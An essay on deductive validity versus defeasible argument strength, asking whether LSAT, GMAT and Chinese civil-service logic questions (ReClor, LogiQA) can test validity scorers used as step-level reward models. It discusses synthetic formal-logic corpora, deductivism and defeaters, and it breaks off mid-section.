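# Deductive validity and defeasible argument strength in exam-based tests of informal reasoning

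## Validity scorers and the exam questions used to test them

Several admission exams give the candidate a short argument and a question about its reasoning. On the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which law schools in the United States and Canada use, candidates may have to identify an unstated assumption the argument needs, a flaw in its reasoning, or a new fact that would strengthen or weaken it. The Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), for business school applicants, has the same kind of questions, and China's civil service examination also has a logic section. Since 2020, language model researchers have collected thousands of these questions into datasets. The questions are about ordinary text, and experts wrote both the questions and the answer key.

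One use of the datasets is to test validity scorers, which are models trained to give high scores to deductively valid arguments and low scores to invalid ones. An argument is deductively valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, a relation also known as entailment. Most everyday arguments are not deductively valid. Someone who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained has a good reason but could still be wrong, because a street-cleaning truck would also explain the water. Such an argument is defeasible, and its strength is the amount of support its premises give its conclusion. Most of the exam questions are about strength rather than validity, which limits their use for testing validity scorers.

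### Why train a scorer on validity

A language model that works on a hard problem usually writes out a chain of steps before its answer. Developers who know the correct answer can reward the model just for reaching it, but the model can do so through steps that don't hold up. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, gave GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, sets of facts and asked whether a hypothesis followed. GPT-4 chose the right one of three labels on 52.4% of the items, but backed the right label with a correct proof on only 12.8%. Guessing alone gets a third of the labels right, which explains part of the difference but not all of it. Models have improved a great deal since, but rewarding only the final answer still rewards bad steps along with good ones.

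The usual remedy is a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as, or in place of, its final answer. Training one requires labelled steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) calls human labelling of single proof steps prohibitively expensive, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) treats getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for these models. In one workaround the survey describes, a second model writes several continuations of each unfinished solution, and the latest step's label is the fraction of them that reach the known answer. That fraction measures whether the step is a good place to continue from, not whether it follows from what came before.

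A second problem with human labels is that people disagree. In *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020), three postgraduate students answered 500 exam questions. They averaged 86%, and at least one of them was right on 95% of the questions, so they must have disagreed on at least an eighth of them. These questions had an answer key. Students would presumably disagree more if they had to rate how convincing an argument is, without a key.

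Checking validity seems to avoid both problems. A computer can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the check depends on the argument's form, not its subject. If every step of a solution is valid, a false conclusion can only come from a false premise, so a supervisor could leave the steps to the scorer and check the premises.

Developers could also run the formal check directly on the model's own reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* proposes a reward that is given in full only when every step passes. However, models that reason well in English often struggle to write correct formal code. A learned scorer avoids this problem because it trains on examples labelled by a formal tool and then reads plain English. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes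 a working example called FoVer. Its training set consists of language models' responses to logic and theorem-proving tasks, with the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle marking which steps contain errors. The hope is that training on formal tasks also improves the scorer's judgement of informal ones.

### How a formal-logic corpus gets its labels

A simpler source of labelled arguments is a formal-logic corpus, a set of arguments that a program generates from logical rules and puts into English. Morishita and colleagues built one called Formal Logic Deduction (FLD). Their program works from the axioms of first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". It picks a rule at random and joins further rules to it until it has a proof tree, with facts at the leaves and a hypothesis at the root. It then adds irrelevant facts as distractors, uses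 templates to turn the formulas into sentences, and fills the slots with random words so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

One of the shorter items, trimmed and lightly reworded, has these facts:

- The monomer is a power and an abruption.
- The monomer is calyculate and inflectional.
- The grouper is an abruption.
- The company is a power.

The hypothesis is that the monomer is calyculate and a power. The first fact shows that it is a power, the second shows that it is calyculate, and the rule for "and" joins the two. The label is "proved", and the argument from the facts to the hypothesis is valid.

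To make an item labelled "unknown", the program drops facts that the proof depends on. Without the second fact here, the argument is invalid, because a monomer could be a power and an abruption without being calyculate, which would make all the remaining facts true and the hypothesis false. In the untrimmed item, dropping only the first fact would leave the argument valid, because two others repeat that the monomer is a power. A validity scorer should give the argument a high score with the second fact and a low score without it. For the third label, "disproved", the program replaces the hypothesis with its negation. That argument is also invalid, so a scorer with only two classes groups it with the "unknown" items.

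The program that generates each item also labels it, so the label is correct by construction. Morishita and colleagues generate examples this way because it ensures that the proofs are valid and avoids the cost of annotators. They trained on 30,000 examples per corpus and could have made more. This guarantee holds only if the program has no bugs. The first version of FLD contained some items with contradictory proofs, so the same hypothesis was both proved and disproved. A small model gave both the right label and a correct proof on 66.4% of items in that version and 75.8% in the corrected one.

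The labels also don't distinguish degrees of support. "Unknown" would cover both a hypothesis that the facts make very likely and one that they have no bearing on. Because the corpus uses random words, it can hardly contain hypotheses of the first kind.

### The exam questions

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, assembled 6,138 questions from open websites and books. About 91% come from actual GMAT and LSAT exams and the rest from practice exams. Each item has three parts: a passage, usually an argument; a question, which sets the task; and the options, of which one is correct. The passages are short, around 74 words, and almost every sentence in them matters. The original questions had five options. To stay within fair use, the researchers shuffled them and deleted one wrong option at random, so a guesser is right a quarter of the time and not a fifth. They set aside 4,638 items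 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. (Models can answer some of the test items from the options alone, a weakness that matters for reading any score.)

ReClor contains an edited version of a sample item from the LSAT's publisher. Where drivers may choose whether to use headlights in good visibility, those who always use them have fewer collisions than those who use them only when visibility is poor. Yet laws that make headlights compulsory at all times don't reduce the total number of collisions. Test takers must choose the option that best resolves this discrepancy. The correct option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when no law requires it, so their careful driving, rather than their headlights, explains why they have fewer collisions. ReClor omits the fifth option, about places where daytime headlights are illegal.

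Nothing in that passage entails the correct option, and the exam's directions don't require it to. According to LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 7*, more than one option could conceivably answer some of the questions, and candidates should choose the best. They should also avoid assumptions that are "by common-sense standards implausible, superfluous, or incompatible with the passage". Both directions fit poorly with a validity label. Validity has no degrees, so it can pick out a "best" option only when exactly one option gives a valid argument. FLD's random vocabulary is meant to exclude common sense, but the headlights answer depends on it, because the reader has to assume that careful drivers crash less.

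These questions come from the Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, takes the arguments from sources such as newspapers, magazines, scholarly publications and advertisements. LSAC's *Logical Reasoning* lists the skills tested, which include drawing well-supported conclusions and determining how additional evidence affects an argument. Candidates don't need to know technical terms such as "syllogism".

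The LSAT also used to have a purely deductive section, Analytical Reasoning, or "logic games", where candidates worked out what could or must be true under a set of rules. In *A Review of the LSAT Using Literature on Legal Reasoning*, Plumer (2000) estimated that deductive questions made up well over a quarter of the test: all of the logic games, usually many of the Logical Reasoning questions, and occasionally one in Reading Comprehension. Plumer, who had helped write the test for about a decade, thought that it might assess deduction more thoroughly than legal reasoning warrants.

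The LSAT dropped its logic games after June 2024. Two blind candidates had objected that they could not draw the diagrams that help with such puzzles, and in a 2019 settlement LSAC promised to look for alternatives. In *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, LSAC announced that a second scored Logical Reasoning section would replace the games, on the ground that Logical Reasoning already tests deductive skills among others. Across 218,243 test sessions, the mean score was 150.82 with the logic games and 150.83 without them. As of late 2026, the test has four 35-minute multiple-choice sections. Two Logical Reasoning sections and one Reading Comprehension section count towards the score, and LSAC uses the fourth to try out new questions. The layout changes again in August 2027, but LSAC says the types of question will stay the same. Logical Reasoning now supplies 50 of the 77 scored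 questions, according to *LSAT new format* (2026), a guide from the test-preparation company Test Ninjas. ReClor took its questions from Logical Reasoning and its GMAT counterpart, so it is as representative as it was before the logic games were dropped. Researchers who want the games can use AR-LSAT, a separate dataset with 2,064 of them.

LogiQA, Liu and colleagues' dataset, leans much further towards deduction. It has 8,678 four-option questions from China's National Civil Servants Examination. The researchers started with 13,918 questions and removed duplicates, questions with pictures or tables, and questions that did not have four options. Five professional translators translated the rest into English, and three proofreaders checked the translations. Liu and colleagues sorted the 867 test questions into five types of reasoning, all deductive. In one question, the passage says that no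 textile workers live in dormitory area A and concludes that some employees in workshop B do not live there. The candidate has to find the missing premise that makes the argument valid, which is that some textile workers work in workshop B.

A later version of the dataset has 15,937 entries in Chinese and English, according to the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). This version adds a second task without answer options, in which the model reads some premises and a conclusion and decides whether the premises support the conclusion (*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, 2026). This task is close to what a validity scorer does. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) draws a newer set, LogiEval, from the same three exams and several others.

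### Two ways to apply a scorer

A validity scorer takes an argument and returns a number. An exam item consists of a passage, a question and four options, and a scorer can be applied to it in two quite different ways.

One method is option insertion, in which the experimenter adds each option to the passage's argument, scores the four resulting arguments for validity and picks the option with the highest score. The dormitory item suits this method because the correct option makes the argument valid and the other three leave it invalid. An accurate scorer can therefore identify the correct option without being given the question.

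Ordinary exam models do something similar. The stronger models that Liu and colleagues tested join the passage, the question and one option into a single text, score it, and choose the option with the highest score. But those models train on exam questions and can learn what each wording of the question calls for. Ouyang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning*, put a special marker before the question to indicate whether it contains a negative expression, such as a request to weaken the argument. A scorer trained only on formal logic has not learned how to treat different questions, so the experimenter has to decide whether the option goes in as a premise or as a conclusion, and whether the highest or lowest score should win.

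The other way is solution scoring. A language model writes out a solution to the question and chooses an option at the end, and the scorer judges the reasoning in that solution. Process reward models, including FoVer's, work this way.

In one item that Yu and colleagues work through, the passage's argument is invalid, but the solution to the question is good deductive reasoning. The passage claims that if laws exist to make people happy, there is a basis for criticising them, and infers that if laws have some other purpose, there is no such basis. The question asks what is wrong with the reasoning, and the correct option is that the argument treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Adding that option to the argument doesn't make it valid, because describing the mistake doesn't repair it, and adding any of the other three options doesn't make it valid either. In their printed solution,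 Yu and colleagues reason that "if not A then not B" doesn't follow from "if A then B", that the passage makes this inference, and that the first option describes it, so the first option is correct. A validity scorer could reasonably give this solution full marks.

So the same scorer could be useless on this item under option insertion and reliable under solution scoring, and a validity scorer's result on ReClor means little without knowing which method the experimenters used. Both methods also leave open whether a scorer that has learned only validity should be expected to succeed on these exams, and whether failure would mean that it learned validity poorly or only that the exams mostly test something else.

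## Deductive validity and defeasible strength

### Two definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains deductive validity in terms of possible worlds. The conclusion of a valid argument is true in every world where the premises are true. An argument is therefore invalid if there is even one world, however far-fetched, where the premises are true and the conclusion isn't. Validity has no degrees, so additional or more ordinary counterexamples don't make an argument more invalid.

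Validity usually comes from an argument's form. "All whales are mammals, Moby is a whale, so Moby is a mammal" stays valid if "toaster" replaces "whale" throughout, so this kind of validity doesn't depend on subject matter. A few arguments are valid because of what their words mean. Govier gives the example "Joan has a cousin; therefore Joan has a parent who has a sibling" in the chapter *Is a Theory of Argument Possible* (2018, first published in 1987). Godden calls this material validity, as opposed to formal validity, in *Deductivism as an interpretive strategy*. A formal-logic corpus that fills its sentences with random words teaches only formal validity.

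Strength, the support that the premises give the conclusion, comes in degrees. Govier reports two arguments from the philosopher D. Stove. One concludes that the next flame will be hot because ten observed flames have all been hot, and the other draws the same conclusion from a million hot flames. Both are invalid, so a validity scorer that judges them correctly gives them the same low score, even though the second is much stronger.

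Strength also depends on what the reader already knows. "John lives in Chelsea, so he is rich" is a decent argument for someone who knows that most people in Chelsea are rich, but it gives someone who has never heard of Chelsea almost no reason to think John is rich.

### Adding premises

Valid arguments stay valid whatever anyone adds to their premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* states it as follows, where Γ and Δ are any sets of premises, p is a conclusion, ⊨ means "entails" and ∪ joins two sets into one:

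If Γ ⊨ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p.

This follows because any world in which every member of the enlarged set is true is also a world in which every member of Γ is true, and p is true in all worlds of that kind. Adding a premise can only rule worlds out, so it can make an invalid argument valid but never make a valid argument invalid. This holds even if the extra premise contradicts the others, because then no world makes all the premises true and there can be no counterexample.

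Unlike validity, an argument's strength can change when premises are added. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry had a quarrel that ended their friendship, but someone has just seen them jogging together. The conclusion is that they are friends again. The entry then adds that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, and the conclusion no longer looks safe. Rows 3 to 6 below continue the story with invented premises. Each row keeps all the premises above it.

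| Premise | Valid? | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A row ended their friendship, and someone has just seen them jogging together. | No | Fairly strong |
| 2. They are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. | No | Weak |
| 3. They discuss those matters only through their lawyers. | No | Fairly strong |
| 4. Harry told his sister this morning that he and Tim are not friends. | No | Weak |
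| 5. Harry never jogs with anyone who is not his friend. | Yes | Complete |
| 6. A neighbour says Harry often jogs with a colleague he can't stand. | Yes | Complete, but premise 5 is now hard to believe |

The strength ratings are rough, and a reader could reasonably raise or lower some of them, but the validity ratings are not a matter of judgment. The argument becomes valid at row 5, and adding a seventh premise could not make it invalid again.

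A reader who hears the neighbour in row 6 should still be less sure that Tim and Harry are friends, but can't give up that conclusion without rejecting at least one of the premises in rows 1 to 5, most obviously premise 5. At row 2, by contrast, the reader could drop the conclusion and keep every premise. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses this difference to distinguish the two kinds of argument. For example, someone who has seen many white swans, and no others, concludes that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan in Australia forces that person to withdraw the conclusion, even though every swan seen earlier was white.

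### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is information that lowers an argument's strength, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. One kind, a rebutting defeater, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The black swan is an example, and so is testimony from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white, even though he could be wrong.

An undercutting defeater breaks the link between premises and conclusion without giving a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's saying so is then no longer a reason to believe that not all swans are white, but this is no evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. More exactly, Pollock describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to deny that the premises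 would not be true unless the conclusion were true.

In the jogging example, the unfinished business in row 2 is an undercutting defeater, because two former partners with money to discuss might go running together whether or not they had made up. Harry's remark to his sister in row 4 is a rebutting defeater. The detail about the lawyers in row 3 defeats the undercutting defeater and restores most of the argument's original strength. Simon does the same for the white swans argument when he discredits Herbert.

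Rebuttal works in both directions. If Jones says it is raining and the equally reliable Smith says it isn't, each report is a reason against the other, and Pollock advises believing neither. Undercutting works in only one direction. For example, Herbert's claim about swans is no reason to doubt Simon.

This account only sorts conclusions into those that survive their defeaters and those that don't, without measuring how strong a surviving argument is. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, addresses the harder problem of computing one overall degree of justification from arguments and defeaters of differing strength. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many rival systems of defeasible reasoning and have not settled on one. A program can label validity correctly by construction, but there is no agreed procedure for labeling strength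 that way.

### Abduction

The argument about Tim and Harry is an abduction, an inference to the hypothesis that best explains the facts given. The term comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it differently; his writings on abduction never mention a *best* explanation (Douven 2025, *Supplement to Abduction*). The textbook rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is to infer, from a list of candidate explanations, the one that best explains the evidence. Induction, by contrast, relies only on frequencies. For example, 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both.

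Applying the textbook rule takes judgement. Philosophers usually say the best explanation is the one that does best on simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, but none of these criteria is well understood. The rule also covers only the candidates on the list. If the true explanation is missing, a reader who follows the rule will choose what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". An abduction is therefore only as good as the reader's grasp of the alternatives. Premise 2 undercuts the jogging argument by supplying an alternative that the reader hadn't considered.

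As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* notes, abductions look like instances of a well-known deductive fallacy, affirming the consequent: if H then E, and E, so H. Another example from the abduction entry shows why this matters for a scorer. You come into the kitchen in the morning and find a plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. That is a strong argument. You could also conclude that a burglar stopped for a bite, which is a weak one. Both can take exactly the same form:

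- If a housemate had a snack in the night, there would be crumbs. There are crumbs. So a housemate had a snack.
- If a burglar had a snack in the night, there would be crumbs. There are crumbs. So a burglar had a snack.

A scorer that judges by form has to treat these two alike, and in a formal-logic corpus both conclusions would be labelled "not proved". That label is correct about validity but doesn't help in choosing between them. Such choices also matter in science. Adams and Leverrier used abduction when they inferred an undiscovered planet, later named Neptune, from the odd orbit of Uranus. They could also have inferred that Newton's theory was false, but after its long run of successes that was a much worse explanation.

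### Is validity the top of the strength scale?

Some textbook writers have presented deductive validity as the highest degree of argument strength. Stephen Thomas's *Practical Reasoning in Natural Language*, which Govier discusses, lists five degrees of support: nil, weak, moderate, strong and deductively valid. If validity were just the top of such a scale, a validity scorer would have learned one end of it and might be extended to score weaker arguments.

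We can measure an argument's strength precisely as Pr(C | A), the probability of its conclusion C given A, all its premises taken together. If the argument is valid and A has some chance of being true, then Pr(C | A) = 1, the highest possible strength.

Valid arguments aren't quite the only ones that score 1. If someone picks a point on a line at random, the probability that it isn't the exact midpoint is 1, yet it could be the midpoint, so the argument from "the point was random" to "it isn't the midpoint" is invalid. This case is unusual, and the more serious problem is with arguments that score below 1. The housemate argument might score 0.95 and the burglar argument 0.01, and the difference comes from facts about housemates and burglars, not from the form of the arguments. A reader who knows only that an argument is invalid therefore knows almost nothing about how far below 1 it scores.

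Govier objects that nobody has said what the degrees are degrees of. They can't be degrees of validity, because an argument can't be partly valid. Govier then asks how one would rank real examples. One is an argument by analogy, that taking tenure away from older professors would be like making homeowners compete with the homeless for their own houses. Another is Michael Walzer's argument that Napoleon could not have sustained losses of 30,000 men a month if he had needed those men's consent. Govier sees no way of telling which is stronger, or even whether both belong on one scale. This doubt has less force for exams, where candidates rarely have to compare unrelated arguments and mostly judge how different options bear on the same argument.

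Validity and strength also behave differently when arguments are combined. If a set of premises entails each of a thousand conclusions, it entails all of them together. The conclusions of strong arguments can't always be combined this way, as Pollock shows with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is an excellent argument for each ticket that it will lose. Together, the conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Pollock answers that we should conclude only that each ticket will very probably lose. A scorer that checks each step of a long solution can therefore establish that the whole solution is valid, but not that it is strong.

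An argument can be at the top of the scale and still have a conclusion that doesn't deserve belief. "Every swan is made of glass, the bird on the lake is a swan, so the bird on the lake is made of glass" is valid, and Pr(C | A) is 1, but the measure takes the premises for granted. To decide whether to believe the conclusion, a person also has to consider whether the premises are true, which validity does not establish.

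### Deductivism

Some philosophers, called deductivists, hold that everyday arguments only look invalid because people leave premises out. Godden distinguishes two claims called deductivism. The evaluative claim is that all good arguments are deductively valid, and the interpretive claim is that we should understand ordinary arguments as attempts at valid ones.

Applied to arguments just as people state them, the evaluative claim has a harsh consequence. Stove's two arguments about flames would be equally worthless, along with most of empirical science. Most deductivists avoid this by supplying the unstated premises. Leo Groarke is the best-known defender of this approach, and Groarke (2002), in *Johnson on the Metaphysics of Argument*, applies it to every argument without exception. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

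1. Anyone who argues from A to C is committed to "if A, then C", because a person who rejected it could not conclude C on the basis of A.
2. Adding "if A, then C" to the premises makes the argument valid.
3. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as likely as its premises taken together.
4. So to judge an ordinary argument, we should judge its premises, including the unstated ones.

Step 2 is beyond dispute. Step 3 answers the common complaint that calling an argument valid implies a certainty everyday arguments don't have. A valid argument's conclusion gets its certainty from the premises, so uncertain premises give an uncertain conclusion. Critics mostly attack step 1, or accept all four steps and question what they achieve.

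In Groarke's method, the deductivist uses the bare conditional only when the context doesn't suggest a more informative premise. For example, a witness says that she saw X commit a crime, and someone concludes that X is guilty. The unstated premise is that the witness is telling the truth. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informal logic, a speaker has worked with many French men, found them fastidious about their appearance, and concludes that French men are fastidious. The speaker must be assuming that those colleagues were typical. In both cases the unstated premise is what a sceptical listener should question, and finding it is the main attraction of the method. The method also spares the analyst from deciding which arguments are deductive.

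### Objections and replies

Govier's best-known objection to deductivism uses the argument "Roses are red; violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue". Adding the premise "If roses are red and violets are blue, then Ed loves Sue" makes it valid. Adding a premise of this kind makes any argument valid, so once deductivists do this, validity no longer separates good arguments from bad ones.

Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, adds that the conditional just repeats the argument, so if we can tell whether to accept the conditional, we could have assessed the argument directly. Better premises are also hard to find. Govier tries to make a short argument about Voltaire and common sense valid without using the conditional or a generalisation of it, and after adding five premises is still not sure that even the first half is valid.

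Groarke accepts that the argument about Ed and Sue becomes valid, but replies that it is still bad because it now has a premise that nobody has any reason to believe. If the analysis seems strained, Groarke says, it is because the example is strained. Groarke makes a similar reply to the objection that deductivism leaves no room for degrees of strength. An argument from testimony is strong when many reliable witnesses make it very plausible that the testimony is true, and weak when it relies on one shady witness. There can even be good arguments on both sides, if Louis saw X commit the crime, Paula saw Y do it, and both are credible.

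These replies work, but they work by giving validity nothing to do. A short calculation makes this plain. Logicians often read "if A, then C" as the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false. On that reading, and taking the stated premises as true,

Pr(if A, then C | A) = Pr(C | A).

The right-hand side is the measure of strength from earlier. So when a deductivist accepts the stated premises and asks how plausible the added one is, they are asking how strong the original argument was.

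The deductivist must take the stated premises as given when judging how plausible the conditional is. Otherwise, the probability of the conditional is 1 − Pr(A) × (1 − Pr(C | A)). If A has a probability of 0.1 and C has a probability of only 0.2 given A, the conditional has a probability of 0.92, so a weak argument from an unlikely premise would seem to rest on a very plausible assumption. Hitchcock (2017), in *Inference Claims*, avoids this problem by reading the conditional more strictly. It is true only if some acceptable general rule covers the argument and would also hold in cases that haven't occurred. Hitchcock recommends that anyone who supplies a missing premise supply that rule rather than the bare conditional.

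General rules tend to be too broad. Groarke once took "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted" to contain the unstated premise "No politicians can be trusted". Shecaira (2018), in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, objects that few reasonable people believe this. In an imagined conversation, the speaker retreats under questioning to a much narrower claim about politicians who make optimistic predictions around election time. The speaker probably had no precise rule in mind, and it may be impossible to state one that is both true and exceptionless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning likewise points out that to use laws of nature in deductions, we would have to list every exception, including those nobody has come across or imagined.

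This makes step 1 look doubtful as an account of what people do when they argue. Hitchcock's own *The Problem of Missing Premises* objects that people who reason in this way have no sense of having left anything out, even when they are working something out for themselves. Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise raises a further worry. The Tortoise accepts A and "if A, then Z", but won't accept Z until Achilles writes down another premise saying that Z follows from those two. Then the Tortoise wants another premise, and so on forever. At some point a person has to make an inference without turning it into a premise, and if that is acceptable eventually, a deductivist must explain why it isn't acceptable from the start.

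Shecaira thinks deductivism is good advice, even if it is a poor description of how people argue. A person who tries to make an argument valid, using only plausible premises, has to state the assumptions that others might dispute.

### What deductivism would imply for a validity scorer

Deductivism holds that ordinary arguments are valid arguments with missing premises. If this is correct, a scorer trained on validity was trained on the right property, and it might seem able to judge ordinary arguments.

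But if an experimenter adds the missing conditional to every argument before scoring it, a scorer that has learned validity perfectly will give every argument full marks, including the one about Ed and Sue. The difference between good and bad arguments now lies in the plausibility of the added premises, and the scorer's training labels contain no information about that. A formal-logic corpus gives a valid argument the same label whether its premises are sensible or absurd, and the random words make most of them absurd. The underlying language model may well have learned earlier that jogging partners are usually friends. Training on validity does not encourage the use of that information and somewhat discourages it, because the plausibility of a premise never helps to predict the label in the corpus.

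Even when the added premises are more informative, a scorer that checks only validity can't tell a plausible premise from an implausible one. Adding "No politicians can be trusted" makes the argument about Jones valid. So does adding Shecaira's careful claim about election years, once the argument also says what Jones predicted and when. Both versions deserve full marks for validity, though few people would accept the first premise and the second is at least arguable.

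## Questions about what follows and what is assumed

Entailment determines the correct answer to two kinds of exam question. Some ask what must be true if the passage is true, and the correct option is the one the passage entails. Others ask for a sufficient assumption, an unstated claim that would make the argument deductively valid if added to the premises. A validity scorer should do well on both, but much worse on two similar-looking kinds, which ask what the passage "most strongly supports" or which assumption the argument needs.

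### What must be true

In one ReClor item, a psychologist says that phonemic awareness, the knowledge that speech breaks into component sounds, is essential for learning to read an alphabetic language. Learning how letters represent sounds is essential too. Yet many children who are taught by the "whole-language" method, which emphasises how words sound, learn to read such languages. The question is what can be "properly inferred". The correct option is that the method doesn't stop some of these children from learning how letters represent sounds. The proof is short:

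1. Anyone who learns to read an alphabetic language has learned how letters represent sounds.
2. Many whole-language children learn to read one.
3. So many whole-language children have learned how letters represent sounds.
4. So nothing prevented those children from learning it.

An experimenter could use a validity scorer here by treating the passage as the premises, trying each option as the conclusion, and picking the option with the highest score. Yu and colleagues explain that the passage entails none of the other three options. One is that the method *invariably* teaches phonemic awareness, but the passage mentions only many children. Another is that learning the letters is sufficient for learning to read, but the passage makes it only a necessary condition. The most tempting wrong option is that the method teaches many children how letters represent sounds. The passage gives this some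 support, since the children must have learned their letters somewhere, probably at school. But they could have learned them by another method, so the option doesn't have to be true.

Some items resemble a formal-logic corpus even more closely. In another ReClor item, a monster is horrific only if it is threatening, and even a physically harmless monster is horrific if it inspires revulsion. It follows that all physically harmless monsters that are psychologically dangerous and inspire revulsion are threatening. The proof doesn't use the condition of psychological danger, which is much like the distractors in FLD.

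The phrase "properly inferred" doesn't always mean entailment, though. One item with the same wording in LSAC's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions* is about the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907. After an inquiry, engineers abandoned the rules of thumb behind thousands of earlier bridges and turned to more rigorous mathematics. The correct option is that the mathematics in those rules had not been enough to guarantee the safety of bridges under construction. In its explanation, LSAC infers that the Quebec Bridge's builders had been following the rules, because the collapse led engineers to abandon them. That is very likely, but it isn't stated in the passage. Even if the rules were safe and the builders had ignored them, the inquiry could still have turned engineers against the rules. A strict validity scorer would therefore give all five options a low score.

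### What the passage most strongly supports

The test-preparation company PowerScore warns that "most strongly supported" sometimes sets a lower standard than "properly inferred". The passage may strongly suggest the correct option without proving it, especially when the passage describes a correlation and the option gives a causal explanation of it.

One ReClor item, for example, is about a nuclear accident. Researchers found radioactive iodine, tellurium and caesium in the air downwind of a power plant, but no heavy isotopes. The material came from either spent fuel rods or the plant's core. Spent rods never contain significant quantities of tellurium, and material thrown directly out of the core would include heavy isotopes. The plant also released steam that may have touched the core, and steam easily dissolves all three substances. The correct option is that the steam carried the material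 into the air.

This is reasoning by elimination, but none of the steps is conclusive. The passage doesn't say how much tellurium the researchers found, so a trace could have come from spent rods. It says only that the steam "may" have touched the core. The material could also have left the core another way, such as in leaking water that later evaporated. So the passage entails none of the options, including the correct one, and a scorer that judged validity perfectly would have no basis for choosing. The steam option is best because it explains the findings better than the alternatives do, so the inference is an abduction.

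### Sufficient assumptions

To find a sufficient assumption, the experimenter adds each option to the premises and checks whether they now entail the conclusion. In one of LSAC's items, critics have claimed that any contemporary poet who writes formal poetry, with rhyme and metre, performs a politically conservative act. The conclusion is that the critics are wrong, and the premises are that Molly Peacock and Marilyn Hacker write almost nothing but formal poetry and are politically progressive feminists. The correct option is that no one who is politically progressive is capable of performing a politically conservative act. Given that assumption, Peacock doesn't perform a politically conservative act when she writes formal poetry, so the critics are wrong.

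A similar option is that no feminist is politically conservative. This doesn't make the argument valid, because it describes the poets and not their acts. A person who isn't conservative might still do something conservative.

The correct option is hard to believe, since progressives presumably do conservative things sometimes, but the question is only what would follow if it were true. Another option, that a poem's political consequences depend more on its content than on its form, is much more plausible and may seem to help the argument. LSAC rejects it because a poem's consequences are a separate matter from whether writing it is a conservative act, and because the passage doesn't describe the content of either poet's work. On this item, a scorer that gave weight to plausibility might do worse than one that judged only validity.

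An argument with a cautious conclusion can also be valid. In a ReClor item, a geologist concludes that a new method of forecasting earthquakes is "unlikely to be useful" because it can predict a quake's strength only to within two and a half points on the Richter scale, which can be the difference between a faint tremor and considerable damage. The correct option is that a method is unlikely to be useful unless its predictions always separate barely noticeable earthquakes from destructive ones. Both the option and the conclusion contain the word "unlikely", so adding the option as a premise makes the argument valid.

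Outside an exam, the test for a sufficient assumption accepts far too many premises. Burke (1985) points out in *Unstated Premises* that, for any invalid argument, infinitely many additions would make it valid. They include the conclusion itself. Exam writers avoid this problem by offering a short list of options, only one of which works.

### Are any assumptions necessary?

A necessary assumption is an unstated claim without which the argument's reasoning fails. In LSAC's example, lava dammed a river in western Asia about two million years ago and created a lake that lasted half a million years. Bones of an early human ancestor were found in the lake-bottom sediments above the lava. The conclusion is that human ancestors lived in western Asia between two million and one and a half million years ago. The argument requires the assumption that the bones were already in the sediments by the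 time the lake dried up. LSAC explains that if this assumption were false, the bones would have arrived later and would be no evidence about the earlier period.

In their 1989 book *Evaluating Critical Thinking*, Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis advise test writers not to ask for necessary assumptions, because "no significant assumptions are logically necessarily made". Ennis's reason is that there is always more than one way to complete an incomplete argument. Most people would complete "Since Mike is a dog, Mike is an animal" by adding that all dogs are animals, but someone could deny that and rely on the narrower claim that all dogs whose names begin with M are animals. Either claim completes the argument, so the first isn't necessary. Ennis allows that the arguer is committed to the minimal claim that if Mike is a dog then Mike is an animal, but this does little more than repeat the argument.

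If Norris and Ennis are right, LSAT questions have required candidates to identify something that doesn't exist. Plumer, then a senior test specialist at LSAC, defends the questions in *Necessary Assumptions* (1999). Norris and Ennis would prefer to ask which option is "probably" taken for granted. Plumer objects that this is unclear, because the probability could depend on facts about the arguer or the world in general, and the question would then test knowledge more than reasoning. The LSAT questions are about what the argument assumes, not what the arguer assumes, because candidates can't tell from a short passage what the arguer was thinking.

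### Plumer's criterion

Plumer starts from the common idea that a necessary assumption fills a gap in the reasoning, and makes it more precise. For a claim N to be a necessary assumption of an argument, it must be impossible for both of these to hold:

- The argument without N is fully cogent.
- N is false.

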